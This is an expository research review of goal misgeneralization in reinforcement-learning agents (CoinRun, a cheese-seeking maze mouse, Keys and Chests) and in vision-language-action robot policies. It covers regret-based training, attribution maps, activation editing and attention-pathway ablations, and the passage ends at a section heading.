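The 2025 study *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* used this kind of input for the corner cheese task, Keys and Chests, and a third task in which the mouse must find cheese that usually lies on a dish. Every maze has 13 by 13 squares plus a border, so each layer of the input, or channel, is 15 by 15. The agent receives one channel for the walls, one for the mouse, and others for the objects. The cheese channel has a 1 where the cheese is and 0 everywhere else.

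The researchers varied $\alpha$, the share of distinguishing levels in training, from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They tested every agent on distinguishing levels, where the proxy and the true goal call for different behaviour. Ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mixture, needed a surprisingly large share of them:

| Task | Object channels | Most training levels | Test levels | Share at which ordinary training stopped failing |
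|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese; dish (six copies) | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Chests; keys; keys held | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

The agents that failed could still find their way around. They did well in the usual levels, and in the test levels they reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use.

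Every object is always present in this input and distinct from the background and from other objects. The network may still fail to use this information, and the three tasks differ in how far they rule that out.

When the cheese is in the corner of every training level, the cheese channel is the same at every step. It carries no information, so the network doesn't need to use it, and the weights that would handle cheese elsewhere aren't trained to do so. Such an agent could fail to respond to moved cheese even though its input is accurate. This explanation is weaker at $\alpha = 1\%$, where ordinary training still failed. The training settings imply about 1.6 million levels over 200 million steps, so these agents encountered cheese away from the corner in more than 15,000 levels. A network is unlikely to need more examples than that to detect a single 1 in a channel of zeros, so the agent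 probably had too little incentive to act on it.

In the mazes with a dish, the agent had already seen the cheese in every position during training. The network might still have ignored the input channel that shows the cheese, because the dish was always in the same place as the cheese and was just as good a guide.

Misperception is least plausible as an explanation in the keys-and-chests case. The agent had to locate keys to open chests and locate chests to earn any reward, so it needed to detect both from the start. When it collects too many keys, it is almost certainly not because it fails to detect the chests.

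The dish task also shows that the form of the input can influence which goal an agent learns. The researchers gave the dish six identical channels and the cheese only one, to make the dish easier to learn about. When they gave the dish a single channel as well, ordinary training became fairly robust, even with few levels that separated the two objects. Adding dish channels made it fail more, although the cheese remained equally visible. This is probably because each of the six copies has its own weights and all of them receive the same correction, so the network's total response to the dish grows about six times as fast. In the experiments of Leibo and colleagues, a large lure had a similar advantage over a small target.

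### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

The study's main purpose was to test a remedy. For an agent with policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$, let $V(\pi;\theta)$ be the reward that it can expect, discounted for delay. Its *regret* is how far this falls short of the best possible:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

If the cheese is ten steps away and the mouse goes to the corner and stays there, the regret is $0.999^9$, or about 0.99 out of a possible 1. If the cheese is in the corner, the same behaviour has almost no regret. An adversary that searches for high-regret levels will therefore find those where the two goals require different behaviour, even if no one has specified the proxy goal.

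The researchers prove two results. In the first, training finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can meet this standard, because it loses nothing in the ordinary levels and the others lower its average reward by at most $\alpha$. In the second, training finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible worst-case regret. That policy is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward after deployment, because the adversary could have chosen the deployment levels. This result requires that the agent can observe the whole level and that the adversary can reach all levels.

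In practice, the adversary keeps a store of levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them. A more advanced version also edits stored levels to produce similar ones. With the cheese in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded at $\alpha = 1\%$, a tenth of the share ordinary training needed. When the editing method could calculate the best possible score exactly, it worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share, down to 0.001%.

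The method was less reliable when it had to estimate the best possible score from the agent's own past results. In Keys and Chests, this version did worse than ordinary training. The agent rarely gets a high score by luck when chests are scarce, so the method underestimated regret in the levels the agent needed.

As with the 2% of CoinRun levels, these methods can't identify the original fault, but their success shows that the network was capable of the task. The methods kept the architecture, channels and number of learning steps from ordinary training and changed only the choice of levels.

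For some agents, the researchers fixed the walls and the mouse's starting point, put the cheese in each of 122 positions in turn, and mapped the agent's average score for each position. Better methods and larger values of $\alpha$ produced agents that succeeded in more positions. Some agents had what the researchers call "blind spots", positions where they failed to collect the cheese although they collected it elsewhere.

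The cheese channel is equally clear in every position, which counts against a fault in vision, despite the name "blind spot". A blind spot might arise because the later layers handle some positions badly, or because the agent's tendency to head for the corner outweighs its tendency to seek cheese when the route to the cheese is long. The maps do rule out a single goal for these agents, pursued with equal skill everywhere. If the corner were its only goal, a mouse would collect cheese only on its way there. It would have no reason to leave cheese in some squares and fetch it from others if cheese were all it wanted.

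## Inside the network: is the target detected less, or does it count for less?

The mice with blind spots received an equally clear cheese channel in every position, so their failures must have arisen inside the network. To find out where, we have to look at the numbers the network computes while it plays. In CoinRun, the network detects a moved coin less if the layers near the input image respond to it more weakly than to a coin at the end of the level. If those layers respond just as strongly but the coin barely affects the network's outputs, it counts for less.

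### A feature for coins

In 2020, Jacob Hilton's team looked for object detectors in the CoinRun agent that they also blinded to buzzsaws. They worked mainly on the third of its five convolutional layers, because they found its features much easier to interpret than those in other layers. This layer has 32 channels, each of which is the response of one filter across the whole picture. At each position in the picture, the layer computes one number per channel, called an activation.

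The team first calculated how much each activation contributed to the critic's estimate, which in this game amounts to the probability of finishing the level, discounted slightly for delay. If $F$ is the part of the network between this layer and the critic's output, $a$ is the full set of activations and $a_i$ is one of them, the contribution is

$$c_i = a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha a)\, d\alpha.$$

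The integral is the average slope of the critic's estimate with respect to $a_i$ as the whole layer is scaled up from zero to its actual values. This kind of calculation, called attribution, multiplies each activation by its average slope to get its contribution. The contributions add up to the difference between the critic's estimate and what the estimate would be if every activation in the layer were zero.

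The team did this for a few thousand frames and put the results in a table $X$, with a row for each position in each frame and a column for each channel. They then used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a table as the product of two smaller ones that contain no negative numbers:

$$X \approx WH.$$

Each row of $H$ is a feature, a fixed mixture of channels, and $W$ records how strongly each feature is present at each position. Because features can't cancel each other out, each one tends to match a distinct kind of object. (Contributions can be negative, so the team first separated the positive and negative parts.) Most features were essentially a single channel.

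To name a feature, the researchers looked at the parts of the picture that triggered it most strongly. One feature responded to coins. A related analysis found another for long walls that face left, like the wall at the end of a level, so the network had at least partly separate detectors for the coin and the wall beside it. The coin feature also responded to a white square in the top left of the picture, which in that version of the game means that the character is moving right at full speed. Coins never appeared in the left half of the picture in training, so the examples don't show how the feature responds to a coin there.

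The feature also produced a false alarm. For a single frame, the critic's estimate of success rose from 95% to 98% because the feature responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as if it were a coin. This didn't affect the agent's play. The shape was next to a wall, and it is not known whether it would have had the same effect away from one.

Such mistakes can affect behaviour. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) describes a Minecraft agent that attacks, and often kills, a brown villager standing still under tree leaves because it mistakes the villager for a tree. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization, although the error it describes is one of recognition.

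Even a clean coin feature that contributes positively in ordinary levels doesn't tell us how much a coin alone would raise the critic's estimate. Hilton's team gave a hypothetical example. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, or add nothing for the coin and 2 for the wall. All three are equally accurate in training, but a coin on its own would raise the estimate by 1 point, 3 points or nothing.

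### After the coin moved

In 2021, jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels with moved coins to find out whether the critic still assigned value to a coin that the actor ignored, or whether both ignored it. The attribution generally gave the coin no positive value. They then repeated the factorization on frames from these levels. Several features had many coins among their strongest examples, some mixed with buzzsaws and others with coloured ground, but none seemed to detect coins independently of their surroundings. The network was sensitive to the coin in some way, but they couldn't tell how, and they called the results "somewhat inconclusive".

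They got a clearer result by tracking the critic's estimate through one run. The estimate may have reacted a little to the coin, but it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the wall on the right.

In 2020, Hilton's team suggested that clear features form only for things that vary enough in training. This would explain why the coin feature depended on context. Layouts varied between training levels, but the coin always stood at the end, so nothing in training required the network to distinguish "coin" from "coin at the end of the level". Two researchers rated features from networks trained on different numbers of levels. Depending on the rater and the training run, they judged 4% to 53% of features interpretable with 100 training levels and 70% to 96% with 100,000. However, the raters had some idea of which network they were looking at, and the team considered the hypothesis "highly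 unproven".

### Why the critic's indifference is not the actor's

Langosco and colleagues ran a larger follow-up test of their own agent's critic in 2022. They averaged its estimates over 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The average estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. A visible coin made no discernible difference at any stage, including the end.

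A critic that assigned value to coins should have reacted noticeably. Even a coin 100 steps away keeps about 90% of its value after discounting, so a coin in the middle of a level should have raised the estimate by a large fraction of the increase from reaching the end. An average could hide rises in some images that cancel falls in others, but it is hard to see why a critic that valued coins would produce that pattern.

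The test measures the critic's output, so it can't distinguish a critic that fails to detect the coin from one that detects it and gives it no weight. It reveals even less about the actor. In these agents, the actor and the critic share convolutional layers, followed by separate layers for each. Neither output can respond to the coin unless the shared layers do, but even then the critic's own layers may not use the signal while the actor's do, or the other way round. Training also corrects the two differently. The critic only has to predict reward, which it could do from the wall in the training levels, while the actor has to choose moves. Their outputs had already diverged at the permeable wall, where the critic's estimate peaked but the actor kept running.

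Whether a coin changes the actor's move probabilities therefore needs a separate measurement. One could use the same images and compare the probability of a step towards the coin's location with and without the coin there.

### Hilton's two explanations

Hilton replied to the 2021 results in a comment on jbkjr and Langosco's post. He had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level, but he was less certain about what happened inside the network. If the coin feature contributes less when the coin has moved, he wrote, either the feature is less active (a change in the "bottom" of the network) or it matters less to the critic (a change in the "top"). He expected a mixture of both and thought it would be interesting to check.

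He also doubted that the coin feature had disappeared. The factorization keeps only the features that contribute most. Since jbkjr and Langosco had chosen the features from frames with moved coins, a coin feature that still existed but contributed less might have been left out. He suggested choosing the features in ordinary levels and then measuring their contributions in the changed ones. The mixed features might also be misleading, because the strongest examples of a feature aren't typical. His own team had a feature whose top examples all contained buzzsaws, although it often responded to platforms without saws.

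A contribution is an activation multiplied by an average slope, so each of his two explanations corresponds to one factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coin at the end of a level produces an activation of 4 and the slope is 0.5 percentage points, so the coin adds 2 points to the estimate. After the coin moves, the activation is 2 and the slope is 0.1, so it adds 0.2 points. Weaker detection cut the contribution to a half and lower weight cut it to a fifth, so together they reduced it to a tenth.

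Hilton didn't spell out a procedure, but the check could go like this:

1. Find the coin feature in ordinary levels and keep it fixed from then on.
2. Draw matched frames with the coin beside the end wall, with the coin elsewhere, and with no coin, in the version of the game on which the network trained.
3. Measure how strongly the feature responds at the coin's position, and subtract the response at the same position when there is no coin.
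4. Measure the slope from the feature to the critic's estimate. Do the same for the actor, using the probability of a step towards the coin.
5. Copy the feature's activation from a frame with the coin at the end into a frame with a moved coin. If the output now responds normally, the fault was in detection. If it still doesn't respond, the fault lies in the later layers.

Nobody seems to have published results of this check for CoinRun, although the weights of Hilton's networks for both versions of the game are public. The fourth step matters most for understanding the agent's route, because all measurements on this point so far concern the critic.

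A low reading in the third step would also need careful interpretation, because the network may detect moved coins through channels other than the feature found in ordinary levels. Similarly, it kept avoiding some buzzsaws after the researchers had cut off its main feature for them. To conclude that the layer doesn't detect the coin, researchers would have to look for the coin's position in all 32 channels together.

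### What attribution maps can't settle

Langosco's team also made maps showing how much the critic's estimate changes with a small change to each pixel. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They concluded only that the wall appeared more important and that the coin might still matter somewhat.

Several features of the maps justify this caution. The team looked only at the size of effects because their direction is often hard to interpret. For example, a buzzsaw can seem to raise the estimate. They divided each map by its own largest value, so the same coin can look faint in one map and bright in another even if its influence is the same. They also blurred the maps, and since the coin is right beside the wall in training levels, some of the blur from one will fall on the other. Hilton's team found that attribution behaved especially strangely in frames where something unusual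 happened, and a frame with a moved coin is unusual for these networks.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, had already reviewed how researchers used such maps to explain agents that play Atari games. They found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to falsify, and proposed testing each one by changing the game and checking whether the agent responds as predicted. Researchers have been slow to adopt such tests, and *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that studies typically make maps for a single agent in a few situations and judge them by eye.

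### A mouse that often fetches the cheese

Researchers have learned more about the mouse that looks for cheese. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of the networks from Langosco's team. It had been trained with cheese placed at random in a region of 5 by 5 squares around the upper right corner. The network has 15 convolutional layers and no memory, and it receives the whole maze as input at every step.

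The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 mazes in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the mouse had to choose at some point between the way to the cheese and the way to the corner. It therefore often recognized and went to cheese in places where it had never encountered any in training. This doesn't explain why it didn't reach the cheese in the other mazes.

Distance turned out to matter. Three distances were enough to predict correctly in 82.4% of mazes whether the mouse would get the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would:

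- The farther the cheese was from the corner, the less likely the mouse was to get it.
- More steps between the fork in the path and the cheese also made it less likely.
- So did a greater straight-line distance between the fork and the cheese, for the same number of steps.

Distance from the corner mattered most: leaving it out reduced accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in the forum post that first reported this work, show a mouse that goes four squares out of its way for cheese in one maze but won't go two squares out of its way in another, where the cheese is closer to its path but farther from the corner. In the model with recognition $d$ and longest detour $w$, the product $d \times w$ must have been more than twice as large in the first maze.

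The effect of straight-line distance is the most interesting, because a mouse that planned well would consider only the number of steps. Mini and colleagues suggest that being visually close to the cheese activates the mouse's pursuit of it. This is the least certain of the three effects, and the team was more cautious about it, too. Straight-line distance from the fork is strongly correlated with the number of steps from it, at 0.886. Across 13 networks trained with regions of different sizes, including the main one, greater straight-line distance from the fork made the mouse less likely to get the cheese in nine, made no difference in three and had the opposite effect in one. The other two distances had the expected effect in all 13.

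Distance matters even though the mouse has the whole maze in view, because convolutional layers pass information only a little way across the picture at a time. Halfway through this network, cheese in one corner has affected only activations near that corner. The fully connected layers at the end combine the whole picture, but training tuned them to cheese near the upper right. Filters that work everywhere could therefore detect cheese elsewhere, but it could then count for little in these last layers.

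### Eleven channels that track the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels by eye and found eleven whose activation pattern moved when the cheese moved. In channel 55, the clearest example, activations were positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere.

To test whether the network uses these channels, the researchers ran it on one maze but replaced the eleven channels' activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the replacement should not change the mouse's behavior when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the locations differ, the mouse should behave as if the cheese had moved to its location in the other maze.

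| Channels replaced | Measure | Cheese in the same place | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | Share of forks where the most likely move changed (200 mazes) | 11% | 40% |
| The 11 cheese channels | Average change in move probabilities (30 mazes) | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, picked at random | Average change in move probabilities (30 mazes) | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The first row is good evidence that the channels influence the mouse's choice mostly through the cheese's location. The second row supports this more weakly than the researchers had expected, perhaps because it averages over every square in a maze, including many where the cheese hardly matters. The 11% and 0.88% also show that the channels carry something besides location.

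Channel 55 marked the cheese in the various places the team put it. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how strongly the channels respond in mazes where the mouse fetches the cheese and in mazes where it doesn't. This comparison would be the first half of Hilton's check, applied to cheese.

### Turning the signal up and down

Mini and colleagues came close to the second half. They set a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5, a large positive value, at a place they chose. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked well for places near the usual route to the upper right corner and less well for places farther from it. One of the researchers guessed, without running the statistics, that editing about eleven activations would bring the mouse to the top left 50% of the time and to the bottom right 14%.

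If the mouse failed to reach cheese far from the corner only because the middle layer responded to it weakly, a strong artificial response should have fixed the problem. It often didn't, which suggests that later layers give less weight to a cheese signal far from the corner. The signal still made even distant squares more likely destinations than before, but it often failed to outweigh the mouse's other tendencies.

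However, the artificial signal drew the mouse less strongly than real cheese did. The team measured how readily the mouse would take the direct path to each square, using the geometric mean of its move probabilities along the way. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this averaged 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all eleven, and it was higher still with real cheese on the square. The network must therefore have other ways of tracking cheese that the team had not found. Some of the failures at distant squares may have occurred because the edits left these out.

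Another edit turned the signal down. The team ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, with the mouse at its starting square, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference is what they called the cheese vector. They then subtracted this vector from the network's activations at every step as the mouse moved through the maze. At the starting square, this restores exactly the activations of a maze without cheese:

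$$A_{\text{cheese}} - (A_{\text{cheese}} - A_{\text{none}}) = A_{\text{none}}.$$

Elsewhere in the maze the cancellation is only approximate, yet the mouse became much less likely to turn towards the cheese. It often behaved just as it did when the researchers hid the cheese, though in a few mazes it behaved differently. A vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first. These results mostly fit Grietzer's earlier suggestion that the edit makes the network locally blind to cheese.

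Adding the vector, which should make the cheese easier to detect, didn't make the mouse more likely to seek it. Grietzer's idea explains this too, since a network that already detects the cheese well gains little from a stronger signal. If that is right, weak detection is not the main reason the mouse leaves cheese behind.

The team built a similar vector for the corner by comparing a maze with a version whose path reached higher into the upper right. Adding this vector drew the mouse more strongly to the corner, though subtracting it didn't weaken the attraction. Adding the corner vector and subtracting the cheese vector together produced both effects. The mouse therefore appears to have at least partly separate tendencies to go towards the cheese and towards the corner. If so, it can detect the cheese and still pass it by because the corner attracts it more.

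### Channels that point the wrong way

In July 2023, another researcher looked for the error in the last convolutional layer of the same network. The researcher compared mazes that differed in a single wall, so that the path to the cheese led up in one and right in the other, and found channels that seem to represent directions. The mouse goes up when the activations of channel 121 add up to a large number, and right when those of channel 73 do.

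These channels pointed to the cheese when it was in the training region, but often to the corner when it was elsewhere. The researcher took forks in the path where channel 73 was highly active and counted where a step to the right would lead. When the cheese was in the training region, that step led to the cheese at 98% of the forks. When the cheese was outside the region, it led to the cheese at 33% and to the corner at 67%. The mouse went right almost every time in both cases.

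If the middle layer marks distant cheese correctly and the last convolutional layer often points away from it, the error arises between the two layers, after the network has detected the cheese. In Hilton's terms, that would be a fault in the top of the network. But the evidence for the two layers comes from separate experiments, and nobody has traced the signal through both in the same set of mazes.

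The researcher also set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom right corner, and the mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. This confirms that the channel drives the mouse upwards. It is weaker evidence that the wrong goal is located in the channel, because reaching cheese at the bottom of a maze rarely requires going up, so suppressing upward moves would help almost any mouse find it.

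### A belief about the cheese or a motive to reach it

Turner and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. A reader of their post asked why it wasn't just the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. The channel changes when the cheese moves, as a belief about its location should. On this reading, when the researchers set an activation by hand, they gave the mouse a false belief about the cheese's location and did not change its goal.

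Grietzer replied that the channels don't all have the same function. Several mark the cheese, but each seems to set off a computation that favours going to it under slightly different conditions. Editing channel 42, for example, had a much more local effect than editing channel 55. One would expect the channels to be more interchangeable if they only encoded the cheese's location for the rest of the network to use.

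Another of the researchers thought the contrast itself was mistaken. He used "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean all the computation that attracts the mouse to a place and keeps that place matched to the cheese. Under that definition, changing where the mouse locates the cheese is one way of changing the motivation. Any motive in a network must be made of parts that are not motives themselves, so it shouldn't be surprising that one of those parts only marks a position.

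The reader accepted that motives are made of simpler parts but still saw a practical difference between editing an agent's beliefs and editing its aims. Editing a belief controls an agent only if you can predict what the agent will do with that belief. That may be impossible for an agent that makes complicated plans, so the reader would rather edit whatever sets its aims. The researcher agreed.

The reader's distinction seems more useful for a missed target because it matches the two repairs. The network's perception needs improving if a channel marks the wrong place, whereas the later layers need changing if the channel marks the right place and the mouse still heads for the corner. But the experiments on channel 55 can't establish that it is a belief in the full sense. A belief about where the cheese is should be available for other purposes, such as avoiding the cheese, and this network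 has only ever used the location to go there. One could train the network a little further with a penalty for touching cheese. If channel 55 kept marking the cheese while the mouse learned to stay away, the channel would look much more like a belief.

The cheese vector raises the same question about a whole layer. A second reader pointed out that subtracting it from the picture would just erase the cheese. Subtracting it in later layers should also erase the cheese as long as the network is still working out what is in the picture. The mouse would then start planning its moves at the layer where the subtraction stops acting like erasure. Testing for that layer would locate the border between recognition and choice instead of assuming one, although the border may be gradual.

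Later work sets stricter requirements for such experiments. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) stresses that being able to read information from a network doesn't show that the network uses it, and that an edit should change the intended information without damaging the rest. It compares its edits with random edits, edits aimed at the wrong target, and no edit. The maze study met part of this standard by replacing eleven random channels for comparison.

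Researchers have also looked for the target inside robot policies. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) changes the object named in a robot's instruction while keeping the scene the same, then trains simple classifiers to identify the new target from the activations of two policies, $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7. If the classifiers succeed, that would show that the network still encodes which object it was told to fetch, but not whether that information controls where the arm goes.

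## Robots that return to where an object used to be

A *vision-language-action model* is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the butter and place it in the basket", and outputs movements of a robot arm. Engineers usually start with a model that can already answer questions about images, then train it on large collections of robot recordings and finally on demonstrations of the particular tasks. Most of this training is imitation, which adjusts the network to match the demonstrator's movements and uses no reward. A demonstration doesn't show whether the demonstrator was aiming for the butter or for the spot on the table where it sat, because the hand goes to both.

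Many researchers test these models on LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. In its Object suite, for example, the arm puts a named grocery item into a basket. A task's demonstrations and its standard test all use nearly the same layout, so an arm can pass by going to where the object was in training, much as an agent in CoinRun could pass by running right.

### Grasping at air

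In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested OpenVLA, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ on changed layouts. They report that these models complete more than 90% of the standard tests. When they moved the objects, OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ failed almost everywhere, while $\pi_{0.5}$ did a little better, succeeding 38% of the time in one suite.

They also tried stranger changes to a task in which the arm fetches a bottle of salad dressing:

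- When they put alphabet soup in the bottle's place, the arm grasped the soup.
- When they took the bottle away, the arm went to the usual spot and closed on nothing.
- When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm fetched the salad dressing anyway.

In another test, they moved the target away from its training position. OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ never succeeded beyond 0.2 units, and $\pi_{0.5}$ stopped succeeding at about 0.4. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, later worked out from the benchmark's files that 0.1 units is 7 cm, so these limits are about 14 and 28 cm.

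Zhou and colleagues describe the failures as "hallucinations" of perception and conclude that the models neither check whether the object is there nor work out where it is. The behaviour is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks. In the most striking result, the arm grasps at empty space after the bottle has been removed, but the arm had no correct move to make. Every demonstration includes a grasp, so even a model that detected the bottle was gone would never have learned to keep still.

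When the target has been moved, a correct movement is still possible, but if the robot returns to the target's training position, either misperception or a wrong goal could explain the error. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhou and colleagues blame memorized movements. That is a different explanation, because a model could repeat a memorized movement whether or not it recognized the object.

### Asking for a different object

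In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the instruction but not the scene. For example, they asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where the arm had always fetched the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to fetch the original object. Deleting the instruction made little difference to OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, in the Object suite.

The arm can evidently handle the soup it keeps fetching, so this is not a general failure of vision. Success also collapsed when the researchers blacked out all the images, so the models needed their cameras. The images seem to have determined which familiar task the arm carried out, regardless of the instruction. In a separate test, several models coped well with extra objects on the table but did much worse when the target moved. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had learned positions rather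 than what the objects are. But the changed request doesn't show whether the network could have located the tomato sauce, because the instruction had so little influence on what the arm did.

LIBERO-PRO also has tests with a changed task, but Singh and Kanjilal found that its software takes the instruction from the name of the task file, which stays the same when the task changes. With the usual set-up, the arm therefore gets the old instruction and the software grades it on the new one. They cite an independent check in which $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 4% of these tests with the old instruction and in 26% with the new one. The published scores don't show which instruction each model received. The request was missing from the observation, as it was when the lines vanished from the maze agent's image. This fault doesn't affect the tests that only move objects, because there the instruction stays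 the same.

### Three places the arm could go

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran both kinds of test on six models, using five tasks from the Object suite. They recorded where the gripper first closed rather than whether the task succeeded, because an arm can go to the right object and then fumble it. They count a *reach* when the gripper first closes on the requested object.

In the moved-object test, the researchers swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but kept the instruction the same. An arm that returns to the old place could equally be following the scene, because the target in that scene had always been there, or the instruction, because the named object, such as the butter, had always been there.

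The changed-request test separates these possibilities. The scene stays as it was in training, but the instruction names another object in it. The researchers chose scenes in which that object isn't where it stood in its own demonstrations. The arm can then reach for three places: where the scene's usual target is, where the requested object stood in training, or where the requested object is now. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the gripper first closed at each place.

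| Model | Moved object: training place | Moved object: the object itself | Changed request: scene's usual target | Changed request: named object's training place | Changed request: the named object itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 100 | 0 | 83.5 | 15 | 0 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 99.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0 |
| $\pi_0$ | 98.5 | 0 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 |
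| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 60.5 | 21 | 18 | 78.5 | 1 |

The first three models take what Zhang and colleagues call a *scene shortcut*. They go to where the scene's target used to be, almost regardless of the instruction. The three $\pi$ models take an *instruction shortcut*. Given the word "butter", they move the arm to where the butter was in training, even though something else is there now.

Five of the models behave almost identically in the moved-object test, so the test doesn't show that the instruction hardly affects three of them and determines the destination for the other two. The remaining model, $\pi_{0.5}$, found the moved object in 42 of 200 runs, so it must sometimes use the object's current position, although it usually goes elsewhere.

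### Attention that follows the object

These networks cut the images into patches and the instruction into pieces of words, and represent each patch or piece as a *token*. In every layer, each token takes in information from other tokens, and weights called attention determine how much it takes from each. Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly the tokens of an object's name attend to each part of the image, before and after the object moved.

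They first examined PaliGemma, the vision-language model underlying all three $\pi$ models. When a wine bottle moved, the attention from its name moved with it. Among the robot policies, this happened clearly only in $\pi_{0.5}$, where the share of attention on the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30%. Averaged over nine objects, the name's attention to the moved object in $\pi_{0.5}$ was 6.4 times the average for the image. When the instruction named a different object, that part of the image got only 1.3 times the average. In the four other models measured, attention from the object's own name was 0.8 to 1.5 times the average.

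The difference existed before the models were trained on the LIBERO demonstrations. The general robot training that produced $\pi_0$ and $\pi_0$-FAST seems to have weakened an ability that PaliGemma had, whereas $\pi_{0.5}$ kept it.

High attention doesn't prove that the network uses the information. In a second measurement, the researchers changed only the object's name in the instruction and looked at which image tokens changed. In $\pi_{0.5}$, the tokens for the two named objects changed 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as those for the rest of the image. In $\pi_0$, they changed only about half as much as the rest. The name's effect is therefore concentrated on the named objects in $\pi_{0.5}$ but not in $\pi_0$. Neither measurement shows what determines where the arm moves.

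### Cutting one connection at a time

To find that out, Zhang and colleagues blocked one of the two routes by which the instruction can affect the movements and left the other open. On the *grounding pathway*, image tokens attend to the instruction, and the tokens that produce the movements then attend to the image tokens. On the *direct pathway*, the movement tokens attend to the instruction itself. They blocked a route with a mask that set the relevant attention weights to zero in every layer.

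If the network locates the object but doesn't use the location, closing the grounding pathway should change nothing. If it does use the location, closing the grounding pathway should make reaches less common. If the direct pathway pulls the arm away from the object, closing the direct pathway should make reaches more common.

The researchers used a strict count. In two of the five tasks, the moved object happens to stand at a place where other tasks had their targets, so an arm might go there out of habit. They left reaches in those tasks out of the count but kept all 200 runs in the total. (The last column covers every task, which is why it can be higher than the number of reaches.)

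| Model | Pathway closed | Reaches of the moved object | First closes at the training place | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Grounding | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |
| $\pi_0$ | None | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| $\pi_0$ | Grounding | 0 | 126 | 22 |
| $\pi_0$ | Direct | 0 | 198 | 0 |
| $\pi_0$ | Both | 2 | 128 | 19 |

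Both predictions held in $\pi_{0.5}$. Closing the grounding pathway eliminated every reach toward the moved object, and closing the direct pathway more than doubled the number of these reaches. The network therefore locates the moved object and uses that location, but the direct pathway usually overrides the grounding pathway.

Damage from cutting connections doesn't explain why the reaches disappeared. With the objects in their usual places, the arm still reached the target in 213 of 250 runs without the grounding pathway, and in 199 of 200 without the direct one. Damage also can't explain why closing the direct pathway raised the number of completed tasks from 15 to 81. Training didn't correct the conflict because either pathway alone is usually enough when the object is in its usual place, so the demonstrations did little to train the network to favor one over the other.

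Another experiment supports the claim that the direct pathway carries a remembered place. The researchers gave the image tokens and the movement tokens different instructions. In a task with orange juice, they gave the movement tokens the instruction for another object. The gripper then first closed at that object's training place in 16 of 50 runs, which it never did with the original instruction. When the image tokens got no instruction, the gripper went there in all 50 runs.

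With both pathways closed, no information from the instruction can reach the arm, yet the arm still went to the training place in 86 of 200 runs. Only the pictures could have guided it there, so $\pi_{0.5}$ probably also has a scene shortcut, which the stronger shortcut through the direct pathway hides.

In $\pi_0$, neither cut produced more than chance reaches by the strict count. We'd expect this if the network doesn't locate the object, because the shortcut would then have nothing to override. The 22 tasks it completed without the grounding pathway need not be an exception, because in that condition the arm went more often to the other place where LIBERO tasks have their targets, and in two of the five tasks the requested object happened to be there.

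So the two models return to the object's old spot on the table for different reasons. $\pi_0$ shows no sign of locating the moved object by name, which is a perceptual failure. It may also lack any tendency to go to an object it has located, but these tests can't establish that. $\pi_{0.5}$ locates the object and has some tendency to go to it, but a stronger tendency takes it back to the old spot.

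### Strengthening one route and weakening the other

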